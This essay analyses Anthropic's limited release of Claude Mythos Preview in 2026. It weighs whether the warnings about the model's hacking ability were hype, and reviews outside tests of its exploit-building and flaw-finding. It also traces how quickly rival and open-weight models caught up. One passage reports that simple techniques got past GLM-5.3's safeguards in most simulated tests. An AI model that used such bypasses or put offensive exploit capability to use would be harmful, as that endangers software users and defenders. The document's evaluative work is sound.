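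The next day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the announcement showed a need for better regulation, but that the immediate threat was much smaller than the press had suggested. He wrote that, to a certain degree, "we were played". After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, he summed up the company's method in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "scare, hype, release". He noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warning, and that three people who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 post on GPT-2 had since moved to Anthropic. In his view, they had now used the same trick twice. But people who had sincerely worried about misuse since 2019 would have behaved the same way.

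Brian Phillips of The Ringer, whom Naureckas quotes at length for the media watchdog FAIR, thinks AI companies advertise their products' dangers because they are selling a story about revolutionary power. He contrasts them with Ford, which does not promote a new pickup truck by saying how lethal it will make the roads. A modestly useful AI product with some faults, he writes, "is not a trillion-dollar sales pitch". He thinks the story of revolutionary power also makes customers more forgiving, because they take the faults for signs of a disruptive technology. An article that Low (2026) reposted argues more simply that withholding a product makes people want it, and mentions that OpenAI also kept its video generator, Sora, from wide release for many months.

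Companies write many of the frightening accounts of AI themselves. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) traces a popular story about GPT-4 to the model's system card, which left out the prompts and help that people had given the model. System cards look like the safety labels on medicines, but developers publish them voluntarily. The magazine suggests that the fear they produce is better advertising than any the developers could pay for.

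The system card for Mythos Preview was 244 pages long. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it was not selling. The card included scores showing that Mythos Preview beat rival models on tests of science questions and long documents. These scores might interest future customers, but defenders do not need them.

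Sceptics also object that the company making the claim holds the evidence. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, judged the model a modest improvement on Opus 4.6, but admitted that this was hard to tell while Anthropic kept it private. He recommended almost entirely discounting what AI companies say until somebody else has verified it. The technology writer Om Malik (2026) complained that Anthropic named the model and controls both who gets it and what story people hear about it. Anthropic had a reason for some of the secrecy, since 99% of the flaws it said it had found were still unrepaired in April, but a company with weak evidence could use the same reason to withhold it.

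Other critics take the danger seriously and suspect Anthropic of exploiting it. In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, attacked a draft federal AI safety law that he believed Anthropic was promoting behind the scenes. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that he and other policy researchers thought the draft would override stricter state laws and make it very hard for the federal government to stop a dangerous model. They feared that a company known for its warnings was using its influence to obtain weak rules. Outside tests of Mythos Preview cannot refute that complaint, because it does not depend on the model being harmless.

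### Other reasons to limit a launch

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has offered two explanations for Anthropic's conduct. In a memo described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new Spud model will make all its products significantly better*, the OpenAI executive Denise Dresser accused Anthropic of relying on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. She also said that Anthropic had made a "strategic mistake" by not securing enough computing capacity. OpenAI told investors that the analyst Ben Thompson had suggested this shortage may have influenced the limited launch of Mythos Preview, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. OpenAI has an interest in promoting this explanation, but outsiders can compare it and other commercial explanations with what Anthropic did.

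| Explanation | What it predicts that the safety explanation does not |
|---|---|
| Too few servers | Limits on how much customers use the model, whatever they use it for; wider access as servers are added |
| High running cost | General release once the model is cheaper to run, even without better safeguards |
| Protection from copying | Exclusion of competitors above all |
| Ordinary trial | A short test with typical customers, then general release without new safeguards |

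Anthropic was short of computing capacity that spring. The Information reported that Anthropic's services had become less reliable as demand outgrew its servers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), published five days before the announcement, noted that the company had capped usage at peak hours.

Anthropic had also considered giving cost as a reason to wait. In March it accidentally left a draft announcement of the model on a public server. In the draft, Anthropic called the model expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes a plan to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic also warned about hacking in the draft and proposed to give defenders a head start,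 so it had both reasons in mind before the launch.

Prices fell, as the cost explanation predicts. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 came out in June at $10 and $50, or 60% less. But price is only a rough guide to what a model costs to run, and Anthropic said its safeguards had become good enough by then, so the June release also fits the safety explanation.

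The next generation provides a better test. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 available to everyone but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic lists both models at the same prices, $10 and $50. A shortage of servers would not explain why Anthropic restricted only Mythos 5.1. Capacity and cost may well have influenced when the public got a model of this class, but they do not explain which uses Anthropic still blocks.

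Anthropic has denied that capacity was a problem. In late April it wanted to add about 70 organisations to the 50 or so that already had Mythos Preview, and the White House objected. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access to Anthropic's Mythos* says officials, including the AI adviser David Sacks, believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But that reply concerned 70 organisations, and a company could easily have enough capacity for them and too little for the public. The White House's objection also means that Anthropic was no longer the only party keeping the group small, so the restriction is weaker evidence of what Anthropic itself believes.

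Concern about copying explains little about the April launch. Anthropic tries to stop competitors from copying its models through distillation, but it gave early access to Google, whose Gemini models compete directly with Claude.

The claim that the restriction was an ordinary trial has more support. In March, an Anthropic spokesperson described testing with a small group of early customers as "standard practice across the industry". The April restriction went further, because it limited partners to security work, with no general release planned. But developers test every new model before selling it, so some of the wait would have happened anyway.

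### When a restriction is informative

In economics, a signal is an action from which other people infer what someone knows or believes. It is informative only if someone without that belief would find the action not worth taking. A warning alone is a weak signal because anyone can issue one. Giving up sales can be a stronger signal because it costs money.

Suppose that withholding a model for a few months loses a developer $100 million in sales and brings it publicity worth $40 million. If the developer believes the model is dangerous, it also expects to avoid $150 million of harm, counting lawsuits, blame and its own concern for the victims. Withholding the model leaves it $90 million better off (40 + 150 − 100). A developer that sees no danger would lose $60 million by withholding it (40 − 100), so it would release the model. Outsiders who see the developer withhold the model can therefore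 conclude that it believes its own warning.

Now suppose the publicity is worth $120 million. A developer that sees no danger gains $20 million by withholding, so it does the same as one that is afraid, and outsiders learn nothing. The same happens if the publicity is still worth $40 million but the lost sales fall to $30 million, perhaps because the developer's servers are full and it could not have served many more customers. If L is the loss from withholding, P the value of the publicity and D the harm a believer expects to avoid, a restriction separates the two developers only when

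P < L < P + D.

If L is higher than P + D, even a frightened developer releases the model.

Outsiders do not know these amounts, so a restriction can shift their opinion of whether the developer believes its warning but cannot settle it. If an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the developer believes its warning, the effect of seeing a restriction depends on how often developers that don't believe their warnings would also withhold the model. If every developer that believes its warning would withhold the model but only one in five of the others would, the observer's probability should rise to 83% (1 ÷ 1.2). If four in five of the others would also withhold it, the probability should rise only to 56% (1 ÷ 1.8). In both cases the observer learns about the developer's beliefs, and a developer may sincerely believe that a harmless model is dangerous.

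### What Anthropic paid and gained

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that withholding the model had hurt the company commercially, according to the summary of a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In October he answered Calvin by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was holding Mythos back for four months.

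| Costs | Gains |
|---|---|
| Lost sales, of unknown size | Worldwide attention |
| Part of a lead over competitors | Standing with the government |
| Up to $100 million of free use for partners | Payments from partners for use beyond the free credits |
| $4 million in donations to open-source groups | Time to add servers and reduce running costs |
| | Less risk of blame for a serious attack |

Several of the losses are smaller than they look. Anthropic valued the free use at the price it charges customers, and the computing presumably cost it less. Amodei counted his four months from February, when Anthropic finished training the model, but the company released Fable 5 to the public only nine weeks after the announcement. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* argues that a company has little to lose by waiting while its model outperforms its competitors' models. 凤凰网 disagrees,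 saying the wait probably used up a considerable part of a several-month lead.

Lost sales were probably the largest cost. *Against credulous AI hype*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin as saying that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion just before the announcement. At that rate, Anthropic would take in about $5.2 billion in nine weeks. If a public Mythos model had increased sales by 5%, the restriction would have cost about $260 million, more than twice the value of the free credits. The 5% is only an illustrative guess, and the increase might have been much smaller because Anthropic's servers were already full.

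The gains are just as hard to estimate. Marcus's remark about the valuation suggests a very large gain. But in the three months before the announcement, Anthropic's annual revenue rate had more than tripled from $9 billion, which gave investors good reason to value the company more highly even without a warning about hackers.

Anthropic gained some standing in Washington. Earlier in the year, the government had labelled it a supply chain risk after the two clashed over military use of Claude. Axios reported that the White House began to repair relations once agencies started testing Mythos Preview. Official attention also had disadvantages. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add partners, and the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed what iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* calls an export control order. A developer that tells a government its product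 is dangerous may invite this kind of control, though it is unclear whether Anthropic's warnings caused the order.

Because the costs and gains were so uncertain, a company that saw no danger might also have chosen a nine-week restriction, at least while its servers were full. The spring restriction is therefore fairly weak evidence of what Anthropic believed about the danger. The limits it kept after June are probably better evidence, because they frustrated paying customers and attracted much less publicity. But Anthropic may also have kept those limits to avoid another government order, since the government had by then shown that it could shut the models down.

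### Useful to the company and true

A warning can benefit the company that gives it and still be correct, just as burglaries are real even though reports of them help sell alarms. A company's motive is a good reason to give its word less weight, but it does not show what the model can do. DeepLearning.AI writes that Anthropic's caution may be justified but "has elements of a publicity stunt".

The sceptics' evidence needs checking too. Schneier said in an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, that many smaller models were just as capable. Newport cited two experiments in which small open-weight models found the same flaws as Mythos Preview. One of his readers pointed out that these were two reports of a single experiment by the security company Aisle, which had shown the models the faulty piece of code directly.

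Outside tests can settle such disputes without anyone having to judge motives. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, for example, are the kind of verification Newport asked for. Anthropic had to grant AISI access first, and a developer with something to hide could refuse. Agreeing to independent tests is therefore useful evidence of honesty, because a developer that had exaggerated its claims would risk having them publicly disproved, while an honest one would have little to lose.

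## Was the danger as large as stated? Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding software flaws and at building programs that exploit them. Outside tests have since supported a large advance in building exploits. It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws, because cheaper models could already find many of them and companies began to spend much more on looking.

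### What Anthropic announced on 7 April

Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that other developers would soon have such models, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

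The company described three examples that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, even though automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

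Anthropic started Project Glasswing with 11 launch partners, which were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Once the $100 million of free use ran out, participants would pay five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also donated to open-source groups, giving $2.5 million to two security groups through the Linux Foundation and the rest to the Apache Software Foundation. According to the model's system card, Anthropic monitored partners' requests for signs of misuse but did not block any requests, so that defenders could use the model's full abilities.

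Anthropic published a first report on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days it had allowed itself. The report consisted mostly of totals and a few examples.

### Simulated attacks

AISI gave Mythos Preview hacking puzzles that require breaking into a small system and retrieving hidden text. It solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025.

Puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI also used a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

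These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The model started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and setting off alarms had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

AISI later tested a newer version of the model and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the industrial attack in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in 3 of 10.

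AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February it calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. That spring, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than the trend predicted. AISI did not know whether this was a single jump or the start of faster progress.

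### Building exploits

Before the launch, Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could build exploits for an older version of the Firefox browser. It gave the model inputs that crashed part of the browser and asked it to turn one into a working exploit. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6 over 250 attempts. But almost all its successes relied on the same two flaws, and Anthropic had switched off several of the browser's protections. Mythos Preview still led when Anthropic removed the two flaws from the test.

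Better evidence came in May, after academic researchers had finished two harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained full control of that component using 21 of them. Only one other model gained full control, using 2 flaws, and it needed special software built around it. ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws in a wider range of programs and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

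Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's designers, and another expert had privately discussed a way to exploit one of the flaws and dismissed it as too complicated, but Mythos Preview carried it out. This is a single case, but it supports Anthropic's comparison with skilled humans better than a score does.

Anthropic helped develop both tests and ran its own models on them, though ExploitBench's designers checked the results and the records of each attempt. In both tests, the model starts out knowing where the flaw is, so a high score is evidence that it can build exploits but not that it could have found the flaws.

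The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of security tests, most of them about exploits, into a single index. The group's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than expected from the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

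The two intervals overlap, and much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four evaluations: AISI's simulated networks, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, and a test, which Anthropic helped create, of stealing simulated funds from financial programs. All four show Mythos Preview ahead, so one badly designed test is unlikely to explain the advance, but its size is uncertain.

### Why GPT-5.5 first looked equally good

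Some people concluded in the spring that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributes this partly to Anthropic's model having two versions. Several early tests used a version saved before training was complete, while the Project Glasswing partners received a stronger one. The early version was close to GPT-5.5. In AISI's company network test, for example, each succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

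The stronger version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, which by itself is weak evidence that they differ. If two models were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The difference is much clearer on the harder exploit tests.

Many of the older tests were also too easy. A test cannot show which of two models is better if both score close to 100%. Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a popular set of hacking puzzles, in all ten attempts at each. AISI had six tasks that would take a human at least eight hours. Even with a tight limit on how much text each model could process, Mythos Preview always solved all six and GPT-5.5 always solved five. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth too.

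### Did the model find more flaws, or did people look harder?

Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

The increase coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with a surge in spending. Anthropic was giving away computing for these searches, and OpenAI had started a similar programme. An organisation that searches much more of its code will find more flaws even if its tools are no better. Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms has the same weakness, because the firms with access to Mythos Preview received free computing along with the model.

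To separate the two effects, someone would have to give different models the same budget and the same code. The security company XBOW came closest. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that ten experts at the company tested Mythos Preview and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when the models could also read the programs' source code. But Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

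Schneier (2026), one of Anthropic's critics, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In XBOW's tests, Mythos was better when each model processed the same amount of text, but Schneier may often be right when each model has the same budget.

Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage is mostly in how it evaluates suspected flaws. It raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter, partly because it can test whether a flaw is real by trying to build an exploit. This saves human experts a lot of checking. Partners gave similar accounts. Mozilla compared the model to an elite security researcher, but said it had not discovered any new kinds of flaw.

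### AISLE's small models

Critics often cited an experiment by AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models, most with public weights. All eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully worked out the old OpenBSD flaw, which was harder.

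As Newport's reader had noticed, AISLE had done most of the search for the models. It showed each model the faulty code, explained how the rest of the program used it, and sometimes hinted at the kind of mistake to look for. Mythos Preview had started from whole programs, where finding an error is much harder than confirming one in code already singled out. Fort acknowledged this and called the results an upper limit on what the models could do in an unaided search. Others often left out this caveat when they repeated his findings. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Schneier, Marcus and Newport had all quoted the findings.

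After Fort published the experiment, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then repeated the test with six models, three times each. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b classified the repaired code as safe every time, and three others wrongly reported a flaw every time. The core of FreeBSD has about 35,000 files, so a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of them would leave someone 350 to check.

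Fort answered the objection about the search in *System Over Model*. AISLE had GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest model, examine each of those files without being told where to look. The scan flagged hundreds of suspected flaws. AISLE's staff used other AI tools to help review the 30 or 40 that looked most promising, and found several real bugs. One was a memory error about 26 years old, though FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how serious it was. The computing for this and the company's other scans that weekend cost less than $100.

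This is better evidence than the first experiment that cheap models can find real flaws, but it doesn't show that they can replace Mythos Preview. Fort expected the simple scanner to miss most of the flaws that AISLE's more elaborate system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. On a second run, the scanner found the flaw from Anthropic's announcement, but the flaw was hard to pick out among the false positives.

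AISLE says its own system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its work there. The company competes with Anthropic for customers who want this service, so it has reason to play down the difference between models. Still, its main conclusion is plausible, that the software and expertise around a model can matter as much as the model for finding flaws. AISLE did not test whether cheap models could build working exploits, and Fort wrote that this ability was what really distinguished a model like Mythos Preview.

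### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. After weeks of delay, someone else ran the model on curl's code for him. On 6 May he received a report listing five "confirmed" security flaws in about 178,000 lines of code (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). His team spent some hours on the list and accepted one flaw, which it rated low in severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg found the report's bugs, about 20 in all, well described.

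Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools. But he acknowledged that those tools had already been used on curl, so the easiest flaws were gone before Mythos Preview examined it. The earlier tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more for security flaws. He added that the model might do much better on other programs, and he thought AI tools in general were far better than older software at finding flaws.

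A single scan by Mythos, Anthropic's best model, evidently did not find all of curl's flaws. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 flaws that people found in a community effort after that scan. None was rated above medium, and one had been in the code for 25 years. The later finds fit the idea that the amount of effort explains a good part of the spring's increase in recorded flaws.

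The curl result is therefore fair evidence against a dramatic advance in finding flaws in well-checked code. It is not evidence about the model's ability to build exploits, since Stenberg received only a report on the code.

### How many of the flaws were serious

Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws rests partly on the model's own judgement. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws. It rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4%, or 1,094, were high or critical. If the same share held for the rest, the total number of high or critical flaws would be nearly 3,900.

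Software maintainers rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck in September, examined Anthropic's public record of its findings. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers must therefore have given lower ratings to at least 44% of the flaws Claude considered serious. Applying their stricter standard to the May figures would probably still leave thousands of serious flaws.

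Critics also point out that few of the findings are recorded as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by early November, with 217 marked as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. The low number of fixes is discouraging for the project's defensive purpose, but it is a poor measure of the model's ability because findings pile up faster than people can examine them. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand.

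The public record also leaves out much of the project. It covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the flaw does not appear in the record. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but outsiders cannot check that total.

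Anthropic's published figures are also inconsistent. In September its dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws, but Garrity could find only 202 in the detailed record. Schneier had complained in June that the data looked "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The mismatch may just be careless bookkeeping, but Anthropic is asking the public to accept totals that the public cannot inspect, so the records it does publish need to be consistent.

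### The April claims one by one

| Claim on 7 April | Evidence since then | What the public could check in April |
|---|---|---|
| A leap in building exploits | Confirmed, though the size of the lead is uncertain | Very little: the public tests were too easy |
| A leap in finding flaws | Not confirmed for equal spending; fewer false alarms and fewer missed flaws | Whether other models could recognise the few published flaws |
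| Thousands of serious flaws | Probably true; reviewers had confirmed 1,094 in open-source software by May, and the model overrates severity | A few repaired examples |
| Flaws in every major operating system and browser | Confirmed only for the products Anthropic or its partners have named | The same few examples |
| Little need for human guidance | Confirmed in AISI's simulations; for Anthropic's own searches, outsiders have mainly its account | Nothing about how Anthropic ran most searches |
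| Better than all but the most skilled humans | Supported by Mozilla's experience and some exploit results, but not shown across security work in general | Nothing systematic |
| Severe harm if such models spread | Not settled by tests without active defenders; attacks since April are separate evidence | Nothing directly |

The public argument in April was mostly about finding flaws, because outsiders could test that by giving a published flaw to a cheap model and seeing whether it recognised the mistake. Anthropic said it was more worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. That claim mattered most to the decision to restrict the model, but it was among the hardest to verify. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that no public test of that ability was hard enough at the time of the announcement. Better tests followed only about a month later.

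## How long a restriction keeps a capability scarce

Mythos Preview's lead over models that anyone can download lasted about five to eight months, depending on the test. Anthropic loosened its restriction sooner, launching a public model of the same class after 63 days. This time helped defenders less than it might seem, because AI models can now find flaws much faster than people can fix them and get the fixes to users.

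### How restrictions end

A restriction can end because a competitor builds an equally good model. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched an early version of it in AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed that attack, the best in 7 of 10 attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI, part of NIST, is the US government's centre for testing AI models.) The testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions keep, so a rival's release ends the first developer's monopoly but does not automatically give attackers the capability.

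Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing the files. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Anthropic reduced the risk of a leak with Mythos Preview by letting partners use the model without giving them the weights.

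A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The work cost less than $600, and the resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model in their own small comparison.

It is less clear how well distillation transfers the ability to hack. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers suspected Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, of distilling its GLM-5.2 model from American ones. They had no proof, and Zhipu did not respond. The White House said in a memorandum of 23 April that copies made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can look comparable on some tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better,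 even if they're distilled*, argued that the memorandum's claim was no longer consistently true, citing the security skills of Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.1.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits the White House's description. It led a well-known ranking for front-end coding in July, but it did not gain full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in about 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the gap. But a model that had not been trained much on security tasks could get the same result.

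Zhipu did train its next model, GLM-5.3, on such tasks. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and says that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Zhipu may have used other models' answers in that training, but a model can also learn by practising on tasks with a checkable result. Restricting access to a model makes distillation harder, because competitors cannot collect its answers, but it does not stop them from training their own models through practice.

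The developer may also release the model more widely, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 on 9 June, although it sent cybersecurity questions to a different model.

### AISI's measurement of the open-weight lag

A restriction loses its effect most completely when an open-weight model of equal ability is released. In July 2026, AISI estimated how long such a model takes to appear. It matched each leading open model with the closed model closest to it in hacking ability, then counted the months between their releases.

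AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks covering skills such as attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code. It graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners with 3 to 10 years' experience, and 8 required experts. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

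GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI separately judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

The open models were further behind in the 32-step network attack, which each model tried ten times. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models when it came out. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 but is too low for V4-Pro in long attacks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

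The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repeated attempts help little if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step.

AISI gave less weight to the simulated networks because it had only a few of them. It also could not tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep to a long plan. AISI had not tuned its test software to the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The narrowing since 2025 is also uncertain because it depends on two models and the old and new ranges overlap.

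The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched were all older than Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large advance of that April. If open models took longer to reproduce a large advance than an ordinary one, they would lag Mythos Preview by more than seven months.

### Open models since July

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and 76% for the leading American models. Almost four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, open models were still clearly behind.

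On 14 August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu gave selected security partners access in controlled environments in the meantime. Zhipu then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary staged release with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

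GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Fable 5. But it trailed Mythos 5 in building exploits, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%, according to a news agency report by Baptista and Chen.

Anthropic's researchers judged GLM-5.3 close enough to Mythos Preview to count as a match. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic benefits from warnings about a free competitor, but this one also meant admitting that its partners' head start was over. The security news site eSecurity Planet was a little more cautious in its headline, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

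Epoch AI's index of hacking ability suggests a larger gap. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. But on 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described the same result as the level of "6-7 months ago", which would be March or April. The index therefore does not clearly settle whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

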